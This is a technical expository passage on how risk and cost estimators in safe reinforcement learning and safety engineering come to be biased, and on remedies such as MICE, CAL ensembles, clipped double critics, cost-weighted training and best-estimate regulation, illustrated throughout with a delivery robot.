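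Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), raises the estimates only near known dangers. It stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state, the program finds the ten most similar states in this memory and calculates an extra cost, which is larger the closer the match. The critic's learning target becomes

c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′)

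where c_I is the extra cost and β is its weight. The program also estimates the critic's current bias from sampled runs. It raises β when the critic is too low and reduces it when the critic is too high, so a version of the test described above runs throughout training.

The researchers compared MICE with other methods on eight simulated tasks, training each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds. In four tasks, a simple robot or car had to reach goals past hazards or circle inside a boundary. In the other four, simulated bodies had to run without breaking a speed limit. The cost limit was 25. On the speed tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. It matched two methods designed for zero violations and earned more reward than either. On the navigation tasks, it had far fewer violations than the standard methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Its critic's bias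 approached zero.

When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a fixed margin of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. This is probably because a fixed margin raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, which does not help the policy tell them apart. The researchers also tried taking the higher of two cost critics, just as TD3 takes the lower of two reward critics. In two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead bases its correction on disagreement within an ensemble.

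MICE has limits as a safety margin. It can raise an estimate only near dangers the policy has already met. Meeting them first is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road, and for cases like the latter Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data. The formula for β also includes a factor of γ^n after n updates. With their γ of 0.99, that factor is below 1% by the 500th update, so the extra cost fades and leaves no permanent margin in the finished critic. Their proof that the critic converges to the true value assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and unlimited visits to each state, but the experiments used neural networks.

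### Errors that survive in service

Once the robot is in service, engineers can retrain the estimator on what happens, but the robot collects data only where it drives. If the estimator exaggerates the danger of a street, the robot takes another route and the mistake remains. If it understates the danger, the robot uses the street until a collision reveals the problem. Overestimates of danger therefore tend to last, while underestimates get corrected, sometimes only after someone is injured.

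Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces this bias, but it also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

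A learner can underestimate an option just by trying it less often after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The expected average of all the learner's results is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an average below zero. A bad start has more influence because fewer later results dilute it. If the first two results average 1, the expected final average is 1/6, but if they average −1, it is −2/3. The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows.

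So the robot will probably keep overestimating the risk of a street where it had an unlucky first week, even if it still uses that street occasionally. Underestimates can also last a long time if the harm is rare. At a crossing with a 1% risk of collision, the robot has a 37% chance of crossing 100 times without an accident, and that record would do little to correct an estimate of 0.1%.

The two selection effects produce opposite errors. A robot that chooses the route with the lowest predicted risk tends to pick routes whose risk is underestimated, and because it learns only from the routes it takes, overestimates on the others go uncorrected. The same estimator can therefore be too low on the routes the robot uses and too high on the ones it avoids. Adding a margin everywhere might make the used routes safer, but it would also keep the robot off more safe streets.

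### When decisions hide the outcomes

The missing data also make it hard to evaluate an estimator from its own records. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the known outcomes don't represent all defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found the same problem in lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

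The robot's log has a similar gap. At a threshold of 0.02, the robot drives on in 9,415 of 10,000 situations and causes harm in 10 of them. It stops in the other 585. If nobody knows whether driving on would have caused harm in those, the share of dangerous situations could be anywhere from 0.1% to almost 6%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the average of the worst outcomes, and ranks the hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty revealing each one would remove per unit of cost.

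Retraining only on accepted cases can make an estimator worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of case, which always turns out well. Retraining then pushes the model's single parameter to the top of its permitted range, because the data contain no rejected cases that would keep it lower.

Selection can even reverse which cases look dangerous. Suppose doctors decide whom to test for heart disease based partly on a heart trace and partly on symptoms that aren't among a model's inputs. In the invented figures below, doctors rarely test patients who have a normal trace and no worrying symptoms.

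| Heart trace | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested | Ill, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 45 of 93 (48%) | 5 of 907 (0.6%) |
| Abnormal | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal trace is more dangerous than an abnormal one, but among the untested patients, an abnormal trace carries more than 50 times the risk of a normal one.

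Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found evidence of this in real data. They trained three models on heart traces from patients who had undergone an invasive test, to predict which of them would receive a stent or bypass. The models had an AUC between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they were worse than chance at predicting serious heart events within 30 days, with an AUC between 0.381 and 0.478.

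The change of outcome could explain some of that drop, since a serious heart event is not the same as a stent or bypass. Another comparison kept the outcome for untested patients the same, and its results support the selection explanation. Models trained on types of heart disease that show clearly on a trace kept an AUC between 0.680 and 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal trace, had an AUC of 0.310.

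The direction of the resulting bias depends on the information that guided the selection. Suppose the robot stops behind every reversing van, and a remote operator sends it on only after seeing the driver switch off the engine. In the log, driving behind reversing vans will almost never cause harm. A classifier retrained on that log, without the information the operator saw, would learn that these vans are safe, and the robot would start to drive behind ones that are still moving. A designer therefore can't count on every remaining error being an overestimate of risk, even though most errors that persist in service may be.

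### Recovering the missing outcomes

Sometimes the system can avoid a risk and still observe what would have happened if it had taken it. A robot that stops for a child can keep its camera running and record whether the child steps into the path it would have taken. This labels many stops with almost no extra effort, although a child may behave differently in front of a stationary robot.

Engineers can also use shadow running, in which a new estimator runs alongside the system in control and they record its decisions without acting on them. If the new estimator would have stopped where the existing system drove on safely, that was a false alarm. Shadow running is less informative when the existing system stops, because engineers can't see what would have happened if it had driven on. It therefore works best when the existing driver, perhaps a person at remote controls, stops less often than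 the new estimator would.

For the remaining cases, the system can occasionally proceed despite an alarm. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a filter that determines which of an AI system's proposed actions go ahead, and therefore which outcomes the system can learn from. It proposes letting through a random sample of the blocked actions at a known rate that doesn't depend on the filter's scores. Randomising only among actions that pass the filter is not enough, because the blocked ones would still have no chance of being selected. If the robot drives on in a random 2% of the cases where it would otherwise stop, each of those outcomes can represent 50 such cases in the analysis.

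With the previous section's losses of 1 unit for a needless stop and 99 for a missed hazard, each trial in such a sample adds 2 units of expected loss at a 3% risk and 29 units at a 30% risk. Designers can reduce the harm by having the robot creep forward while an operator watches, but the outcomes then measure only the danger of creeping. If even creeping could injure someone, random trials belong in a simulator or on a closed course with dummies.

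### What a clean record can prove

Trials of a good system often end without a single failure, which doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%.

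The rule can also help show the direction of a bias. If the estimator predicted an average risk of 1% for those 3,000 trials, about 30 should have failed, so it overestimates the risk at least tenfold. If it predicted 0.05%, the expected number of failures was 1.5, and there would be none about 22% of the time even if the estimate were exactly right. The trials would then rule out a true risk more than twice the prediction, but they couldn't show whether the estimate was somewhat too high or too low.

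Engineers can use the same calculation to decide when to relax an alarm. With a threshold of 1%, they need about 300 harmless trials in a row from one type of stop to conclude that its risk is below the threshold. The trials must come from the conditions in which the robot will work, and even a large total may include few of the cases that matter. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials involved a mobility scooter, the upper limit on the risk for scooters is about 10%.

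## Adding caution in training, in the estimate or at the decision

Once engineers have measured how the robot's estimator errs, they can correct it. If they still want the robot to favour stopping, they can weight the training towards danger, add a margin to the finished estimate, or lower the threshold at which the robot acts. All three can produce the same stops, but they affect the estimate differently, which matters because the braking program is seldom the only thing that uses it.

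### What other users of the estimate receive

Lowering the threshold doesn't change the estimate. If the classifier gives a driveway a risk of 1%, the braking program, the route planner and the remote operator all receive 1%, and each can apply a different threshold for acting on it.

A margin on the estimate reaches every component that uses it. If engineers double every output, the route planner receives 2% instead of 1%. It can halve the number to recover the original if someone recorded the doubling. Some margins destroy information, though. If a program raises every estimate below 0.5% to 0.5%, nobody can later use the estimates to tell an empty pavement from a slightly doubtful one.

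Caution in training changes the estimate more. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss of −log p for each example, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers can multiply the loss on every dangerous example by 99. A model that minimises this weighted loss no longer reports the true risk q. Its best output is

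p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

When q is 1%, 99q and 1 − q are both 0.99, so the output is 50%. Including each dangerous example 99 times has the same effect. This kind of oversampling caused the Kawasaki disease model to predict so many aneurysms.

| True risk | Plain estimate | Doubled estimate | Output after training with weight 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
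| 10% | 10% | 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

A robot that stops when the weighted output exceeds 50% makes the same decisions as one that stops when the plain estimate exceeds 1%. But the route planner overestimates collisions if it adds up the weighted outputs. On a route past 20 driveways with a risk of 0.1% each, the expected number of collisions is 0.02 per trip, while the weighted outputs add up to 1.8. The weighting also shrinks the differences between dangerous places, since a risk of 10% is ten times a risk of 1% but produces an output less than twice as high.

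*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this formula and its inverse. For a weight of 99, the inverse converts the model's output p into a risk of q = p/(p + 99(1 − p)). This recovers the true risk only if the model has fitted the weighted target well, which engineers have to check against data. Rounding the output can also cause large errors near the top of the scale, where 98% corresponds to a risk of 33% and 99% to a risk of 50%.

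### Counting the same harm twice

Double counting is easy to miss when one team trains the estimator and another sets the threshold. If training weighted collisions by 99 and the robot stops at outputs above 1%, it stops at true risks above about 0.01%. That treats a collision as 99 × 99 = 9,801 times as bad as a needless stop.

A margin for uncertainty can cause a milder form of the same mistake. If the engineers are unsure of the risk itself, they can average the two expected losses behind the threshold formula over the values that p might have. That gives

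E[p]C_miss for driving on, and (1 − E[p])C_false for stopping

When a single yes-or-no decision is judged by expected cost, only the average believed risk matters, not how widely the possible values spread around it.

In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) ask which of two chemicals a person should prefer to be exposed to. Chemical A has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of having a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average risk from B is 1 in 20,000, half that of A, yet many people would choose A to avoid the higher possible risk. Risk aversion doesn't make A the better choice, because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes, getting cancer or not getting it.

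Nichols and Zeckhauser apply the same reasoning to a million people exposed to a pesticide, although the case numbers they print are a tenth of what their own risks imply. Chemical A would cause about 100 cases a year, and chemical B would have a 5% chance of causing 1,000. Some people would choose A to rule out 1,000 cases. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 separate ones, but say that if they are, the extra harm should be counted in the value placed on the outcome, not in the risk estimate.

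The average believed risk can differ from the most likely one. Suppose the robot's model gives a mobility scooter a risk of 0.4%, and the engineers think there is a 90% chance that this is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 10%. The average is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.36%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the robot should stop. Raising the estimate from 0.4% to 1.36% corrects it for the engineers' uncertainty without adding an extra margin.

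If the pessimistic figure is 4% instead, the average is 0.76% and the robot should drive on. An engineer who enters the pessimistic figure to be safe makes the robot stop, which raises the expected loss from 0.7524 to 0.9924 units. The temporary margin for unfamiliar objects is therefore justified up to the average, and any larger margin needs a separate reason.

### Training with the costs built in

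Weighting more harmful errors more heavily in training might still be worthwhile if it made the model concentrate on them. Autor and colleagues tested this on two standard image tasks. One used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or no finding. The other used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs of everyday objects. In each experiment, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other.

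They compared two procedures. In weighted training, the network learned from the weighted loss. In the alternative, it learned from the ordinary loss, and the researchers then converted its probabilities with the formula above. They ran each procedure five times and scored both on the weighted loss for unseen images, the very quantity that weighted training tries to minimise. They also scored the final classifications, with a correct answer counting 99 times as much for the emphasised class. These are the averages:

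| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, plain training then adjustment | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, plain training then adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
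| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

A lower loss and a higher decision score are better. Plain training followed by adjustment had a lower average loss than weighted training for every class. For every class except infiltration, its worst run also had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The decisions improved less, since a better probability changes a decision only near the threshold, and for cardiomegaly and infiltration they didn't improve at all. The pneumonia decision score is also noisy. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and a similar share of the test images would be only about 55 cases.

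Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a loss function rewards: choosing the right output given what the model has learned, and learning to tell cases apart. The weights reward the first correctly, but they weaken the reward for the second. With a weight of 99, an output close to 100% is nearly optimal for any case with a substantial risk, so learning how large the risk is barely lowers the loss.

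For example, suppose a model treats two equally large groups of patients, with risks of 10% and 50%, as one group. When it learns to distinguish them, the ordinary loss falls by 0.102. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02 (a ratio of 99 and an average of 1), the weighted loss falls by only 0.008. Multiplying both weights by a constant wouldn't help, because engineers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

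At low risks the effect can reverse, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. If the two groups have risks of 0.1% and 1.9%, learning to distinguish them lowers the ordinary loss by 0.0050 and the weighted loss by 0.0057. The robot's 1% threshold lies between those risks, so the weights may not impair the learning that matters most for its braking decision.

There may also be a simpler explanation for the results. With a weight of 99, the 0.3% of images that show pneumonia carry almost a quarter of the total weight, so chance features of a few images can strongly influence the model. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that plain training would then give better results even without the adjustment, and they found the opposite. That objection is not decisive, because unadjusted outputs estimate a different quantity.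 The explanation for the experimental result is therefore less certain than the result itself.

On the pneumonia task, unweighted training with unadjusted outputs did clearly worse than weighted training on both the weighted loss and the decisions. A team that removes the weights from training and forgets to adjust the threshold will therefore make its system worse.

The advantage may also be small for a robot that only has to choose between stopping and driving on. When some of the same researchers reduced the X-ray task to pneumonia or no pneumonia, the differences were statistically significant but economically small. Komisarenko and Kull's results also count against a general ban on adding caution in training. They favoured putting uncertain costs into the training loss, which improved accuracy and squared error as well as cost. But their losses spread the cost over a range of values,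 a gentler change than a fixed weight of 99.

Even where the two procedures perform equally well, plain training makes later changes easier. If the company revises its view of how bad a collision is, it can change the threshold in a minute, whereas a model trained with the old weight must be retrained or have its outputs converted.

### Training on the errors that matter

A weight of 99 applies equally to every dangerous example. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues instead made training depend on each error's consequences. They studied systems in which a camera-based model estimates the situation and a fixed controller acts on the estimate. For every situation and every possible error, they calculated how bad the later outcomes would be on average, with an option to average over only the worst ones.

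They used this risk function in two ways. The first was to add it to the training loss, so that when the model has to be wrong, it tends to be wrong in the less harmful direction. The second was to collect more training images in situations where an error makes a large difference. They measured that difference as the risk under the worst error minus the risk under no error:

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

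Here, s is the situation, ε is the error and ρ is the risk function. A situation that will end badly regardless of the model's output gets a low weight, even though it is extremely dangerous.

The simplest test was a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, overestimating the lean still makes the motor push the right way, but underestimating it can leave the motor idle while the pendulum falls. When it leans the other way, the safer error has the opposite sign, so no constant margin would work. Adding the risk term raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing the examples by risk raised the average from 152 steps to 500.

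The larger test used a simulated aircraft that looks for other aircraft with a camera. Encounters with just enough time left to avoid a collision got the highest weights. The researchers trained three networks by each method and ran them through 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft did nothing. Adding the risk term alone reduced near-collisions only slightly. Choosing the training images by risk reduced them by 33%, and using both methods reduced them by 37%.

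Most of the improvement on the aircraft task therefore came from giving the model better examples, which is compatible with what Autor and colleagues found. Extra images of difficult encounters add information that giving more weight to existing images does not. Corso and colleagues did not include the baseline with a lower detection threshold among their four systems, so it is unclear whether that simpler change would have done as well. They also assumed that false detections affect efficiency but not collision risk. That may be reasonable in open sky, but a delivery robot that stops for a false detection halfway across a road could be hit.

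For the robot, this method would mean collecting more images of children and vans at distances where braking still helps. Dangerous cases will then be more common in the dataset than on the streets, so engineers should correct the output for the true base rate before anyone reads it as a probability.

### How hidden margins add up

Government agencies argued about the same choice decades before learned estimators were common. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote about US agencies that regulate cancer-causing substances. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), assessors gave officials a "plausible upper bound" on the risk, usually without the most likely figure or the range. They reached the bound by making a cautious assumption at each step of the assessment.

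Such margins multiply across the factors that determine a risk. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, doubling each of five factors makes the estimate 32 times too high. They also report an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which two options for each of three assumptions produced estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

Margins can also accumulate in a robot's software. If one team doubles the estimated chance that an object is a person, another doubles the estimated chance that the person will step out, and a third doubles the estimated chance that braking will fail, the 1% threshold is effectively 0.125%, even though each team would regard its own margin as modest. A margin also compounds when it is inside a repeated calculation. If the robot combines evidence from ten camera frames by multiplying odds, exaggerating each frame's contribution by 20% raises the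 final odds about sixfold.

Uneven margins can also rank dangers in the wrong order. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, one substance is actually twice as dangerous as a second, but assessors exaggerate the first's risk by a factor of 2 and the second's by a factor of 10. The safer substance then appears 2.5 times as dangerous. This can happen even when assessors apply the same rule to every substance. If they always use the most sensitive animal species, the estimate tends to rise with the number of species tested, so the best-studied substance can look the most dangerous. Similarly, a robot that exaggerates the danger of an unfamiliar side street might choose a more dangerous main road.

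Nichols and Zeckhauser also warn that officials who discover the exaggeration will start to discount the figures, each by a different amount. They propose that scientists report a range of estimates with a probability for each, and that officials act on the average. If the public dreads cancer more than other causes of death, officials can give each cancer death more weight, but they shouldn't count more deaths than they expect. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that for some steps, such as inferring human risk from animal tests, the probabilities would have to come from experts' judgement.

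A letter in reply, the Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, disputes Nichols and Zeckhauser's description, stating that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had relied on best estimates, not upper bounds. By defending the agency on those grounds, the letter comes close to accepting Nichols and Zeckhauser's standard. In *Discover*'s *Who's Exaggerating?*, the agency's director of health standards disputed the charge that risk experts are overcautious. However, *Resources*' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reports that every re-evaluation proposed by the late 1980s had lowered the risk figure, generally about tenfold. The substances re-evaluated may not have been typical, since a high estimate gives industry a reason to request a re-evaluation.

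### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

Nuclear regulation offers a practical alternative to hidden margins. US reactor operators must calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get if a pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water. Older rules required deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In a rule published in the Federal Register (1988), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded from years of research that real temperatures would be much lower than this method predicted. It also found that the method was restricting some reactors unnecessarily and could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures.

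The rule gave operators a second option, which is to calculate what would realistically happen, estimate the uncertainty, and show that the result is very likely to stay within the limits. In practice, this means a probability of at least 95%. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, keeps a maximum temperature of 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The caution now enters when the operator compares the calculation with the limit, and anyone can see how large it is. The NRC considered requiring an additional fixed margin but decided against it because it would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation.

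The NRC's reporting requirements would suit learned estimators too. Some companies wanted to report only the errors that made the calculated temperature too low. The NRC refused because, it said, a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. Operators must report within 30 days once errors and changes add up to more than 50 °F, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. An error of 60 °F upwards and one of 55 °F downwards count as 115 °F, not 5 °F. Two large opposite errors in a robot's risk estimator could likewise go unnoticed while its collision rate is low, and a software update that corrects only one of them could then raise that rate.

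The NRC let operators keep the older, pessimistic method because it judged that both options protect the public adequately. Many operators saw no reason to change, and most evaluations still used the pessimistic method when the NRC revised it in 2000. A pessimistic calculation can be a sensible choice when it is cheaper than a realistic one and the resulting restrictions cost little.

### Cautious actions and biased beliefs

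The evolutionary debate over error management depends on the same distinction between an estimate and a decision. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) explain biased human judgements, on matters from when an approaching object will arrive to people's own futures, by the fact that some errors are worse than others. McKay and Efferson object that Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, someone who steps around a stick in case it is a snake has adopted the belief that it is a snake, even if they think it very unlikely to be one.

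McKay and Efferson's model also shows why an observer can't infer a biased belief from cautious behaviour. The same increase in caution can come from a higher estimate of the danger, a higher estimate of the harm, or greater confidence that one of the two errors is worse than the other. For the same reason, an auditor who sees where the robot stops also needs the logged estimates and the threshold.

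Bias in the evidence is more troublesome than a cautious threshold because it affects everything learned afterwards. In a model by Efferson and colleagues, a person updates a belief from signals without knowing that some are distorted. If the person expects signals to be right 60% of the time, but they are right only 40% of the time when there is no danger, the evidence pushes the belief towards danger. If the expected rate is 90% and the real one is 80%, the evidence usually corrects the belief. Bias built into a robot's sensing is therefore most likely to lead it to false beliefs where its sensors are weakest.

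### When the estimate itself should carry the caution

For engineered systems, the equivalent of McKay and Efferson's constraint on accurate beliefs is a fault or restriction that a better threshold can't fix.

Choosing among many actions creates such a fault. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions, the lowest estimated cost was about 3.1 too low on average. With two actions it would be only about 1.1 too low, so no single change of threshold suits both cases. Raising the estimate according to the number of similar actions can make it accurate for the action the robot takes, although the estimates will then be too high on average across all actions.

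If a hard limit requires the robot to have a 95% chance of stopping before a kerb, the designer needs to know more than the average stopping distance. For the wet pavement described earlier, with an average of 400 cm and a standard deviation of 50 cm, the robot needs to allow about 482 cm. The estimator should report the average and the spread so that the braking program can calculate the allowance. If the program accepts only one number, the estimator has to send the 95th percentile.

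Engineers should calculate such an allowance once, for the whole system. Suppose the stopping distance is the sum of three independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 50 cm. Giving each part its own 95% allowance adds 247 cm to the average, but a single 95% allowance for the total adds only 142 cm.

Adversaries make past frequencies misleading. Suppose a system gives 10,000 situations a risk estimate of 0.5%, and the estimate is accurate, so 50 of them are dangerous. If attackers then learn to create dangerous situations that receive the same estimate, and add 1,000 of them, the true share rises to 9.5%. The designer can't learn this from records made before the attacks, and so has to raise the estimate based on what an attacker could do. The increase should apply to features that attackers can manipulate, because a uniform margin would also penalise situations that they can't influence.

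Finally, some users can't change the threshold. A company might buy a braking unit that always acts at 50%, though a missed hazard is serious enough in its application to justify braking at 1%. Its engineers can then convert the estimate with the formula for a weight of 99, so that a 1% risk reaches the unit as 50%. They should send the converted number only to that unit and use the plain probability everywhere else. If the supplier later lets customers set the threshold and someone enters 1%, the engineers must remove the conversion, or the robot will stop for risks of 0.01%.

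## Adding a margin with ensembles and clipping

A uniform margin is larger than necessary where the estimator is reliable and may be too small where it isn't. Engineers can vary the margin by training an ensemble, a set of models that predict the same quantity, and using a larger margin where the models disagree. A cruder method is clipping, which takes the lowest or highest of several estimates or caps a number used to compute one. Many of these techniques began as corrections to reward estimates, and some make cost estimates less cautious when engineers apply them unchanged.

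### Mean plus k standard deviations

The usual ensemble estimate for a cost critic is

mean + k × standard deviation

where both figures come from the members' predictions and the designer chooses k. If five critics predict costs of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for driving past a reversing van, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The estimate is then 8.7 at k = 0.5 and 10.8 at k = 2. With a cost limit of 10, the robot could drive past in the first case but not in the second. For a reward critic, the designer subtracts the margin instead.

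Unlike a fixed margin, this one can change which action looks best. Suppose the same critics predict costs of 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2 for going round the block. Driving past has the lower mean, but at k = 2 its estimate is 10.8, against 9.3 for going round. Going round looks better once k exceeds about 0.8.

The members of an ensemble often share the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights. Training pulls them towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but their answers still depend on the starting weights where data are scarce, so they tend to disagree there. This is why disagreement is used as a sign that the training data were too sparse. However, nothing in the training makes the members disagree wherever they are wrong.

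The margin's effect also depends on where the program adds it. If the program adds 0.7 only when it compares actions, an estimate of 8 becomes 8.7. If it adds 0.7 to the learning target at every update, bootstrapping accumulates the additions, and with a γ of 0.9 the estimate settles about 7 too high.

### How CAL uses the margin

*Conservative Augmented Lagrangian* (CAL), the method in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applies the margin only when it updates the policy and the cost multiplier λ. CAL is off-policy, meaning it learns from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. This requires fewer trials, but it makes the critics less reliable because the current policy may act differently from the earlier ones.

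In the first test, SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy method with no such margin, severely underestimated its costs compared with the average over 100 episodes and frequently violated the cost limit. With an ensemble and k = 2, the estimate became an approximate upper bound on the measured cost.

The researchers then varied k within CAL. A larger k generally led to lower costs, but too large a value also limited the reward. At k = 0, there were far more violations. In PointButton2 and CarButton1, where a simple robot or a car has to press the right button without hitting obstacles, CAL without the margin never settled on a policy that met the limit. The researchers used k = 0.8 for one task and 0.5 for all the others. The number of critics mattered less than k, although extra critics helped more in a harder task.

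A margin also rules out some safe policies. If a policy has a true cost of 9 and the margin is 1.5, its estimated cost of 10.5 exceeds a limit of 10. This can sacrifice a lot of reward, because the most rewarding policies are often close to the limit. Since the margin is k times the disagreement between critics, either lowering k or reducing the disagreement can readmit such policies.

CAL does the second by making the policy steadier. Instead of weighting cost by λ alone, it uses

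max(0, λ + b(estimate − d))

where d is the cost limit and b is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 5, b is 10 and d is 10. If the estimate is 10.3, the weight on cost rises to 8, which pushes the policy back quickly. At 9.8 the weight drops to 3, and at 9.5 it reaches zero, so a policy that is already under the limit does not keep giving up reward for more safety. With fewer swings from one side of the limit to the other, the policy visits similar situations repeatedly. The critics get more data on those situations and disagree less, and the margin shrinks.

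During training on two example tasks, the disagreement fell towards zero and the estimate fell towards the measured cost. Setting b to zero made performance swing severely, and setting it very large made the policy improve much more slowly.

In another test, CAL set bids on a real advertising platform under a constraint on each advertiser's return on investment. The data covered 47,244 advertisers over four weeks, and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best competing method and had a lower violation rate (17.3% against 19.5%). That rate is still high enough to show that a conservative critic doesn't guarantee that a policy stays within its limits.

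### The lower of two critics

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proposed TD3 after finding that a common remedy for overestimated rewards, Double DQN, didn't work when a separate network chooses the actions. In TD3, both critics learn from a target that uses the lower prediction:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

This is clipped double Q-learning. Each critic's prediction acts as a ceiling on the other's.

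He and Hou (2020), in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, calculated how far the minimum shifts the estimate. Let the two errors, e₁ and e₂, be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The lower error is

min(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂ − |e₁ − e₂|)/2

The first two terms average to zero. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and its absolute value averages 2σ/√π. Subtracting half of that gives a shift of −σ/√π, or about −0.56σ.

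Taking the lower of two estimates offsets a reward critic's overestimation, which comes from choosing the best-looking action. A cost critic's estimates are already too low for the same reason, so taking the lower one makes the underestimation worse. If the true cost is 10 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 2, the lower of two estimates averages 8.9 and the higher averages 11.1.

The error also grows through bootstrapping. If γ is 0.9 and the minimum is 0.11 too low at each update, the critics end up about 1 too low.

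With two critics, the maximum is the mean plus one standard deviation, and the minimum is the mean minus one standard deviation. Applying TD3's minimum rule to costs is therefore the same as setting k to −1 in the ensemble formula. An engineer can test for this mistake by giving the program pairs of predictions with the same mean, such as 9 and 11, then 6 and 14. The predicted cost should rise as the predictions move apart, and if it falls, the margin has the wrong sign.

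Even for rewards, taking the minimum can overcorrect. He and Hou found that TD3 underestimated values in a simulated walking task where an earlier single-critic method had overestimated them. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, found that TD3's estimates in several tasks started too high and later fell too low. Both groups weakened the correction. He and Hou mixed the minimum with the average, which is like choosing k between −1 and 0. Saglam and colleagues took the higher of two critics' estimates, then the lower of that and a third critic's estimate. With independent normal errors, their rule halves the downward shift.

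### When either bias can help

Removing the bias completely may not be best for learning. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested this in a tiny environment in *Maxmin Q-learning*. The learner starts in a state with two actions. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with eight actions, each of which gives the same average reward plus a large random amount between −1 and 1.

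The randomness makes some of the eight actions look better than they are, so a learner that overestimates rewards tends to go left. When the average reward there was 0.1, this helped Q-learning, which overestimates, find the best policy fastest. Double Q-learning underestimated so much that it settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1, all the methods found the best policy, and Double Q-learning found it fastest.

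For the robot, a cost estimate that is too high discourages exploration just as a reward estimate that is too low does. But the two mistakes in the toy environment lost only a little reward, whereas a wrong turn on a real street could injure someone. Lan and colleagues' result therefore supports optimism more strongly in a simulator than on a real street.

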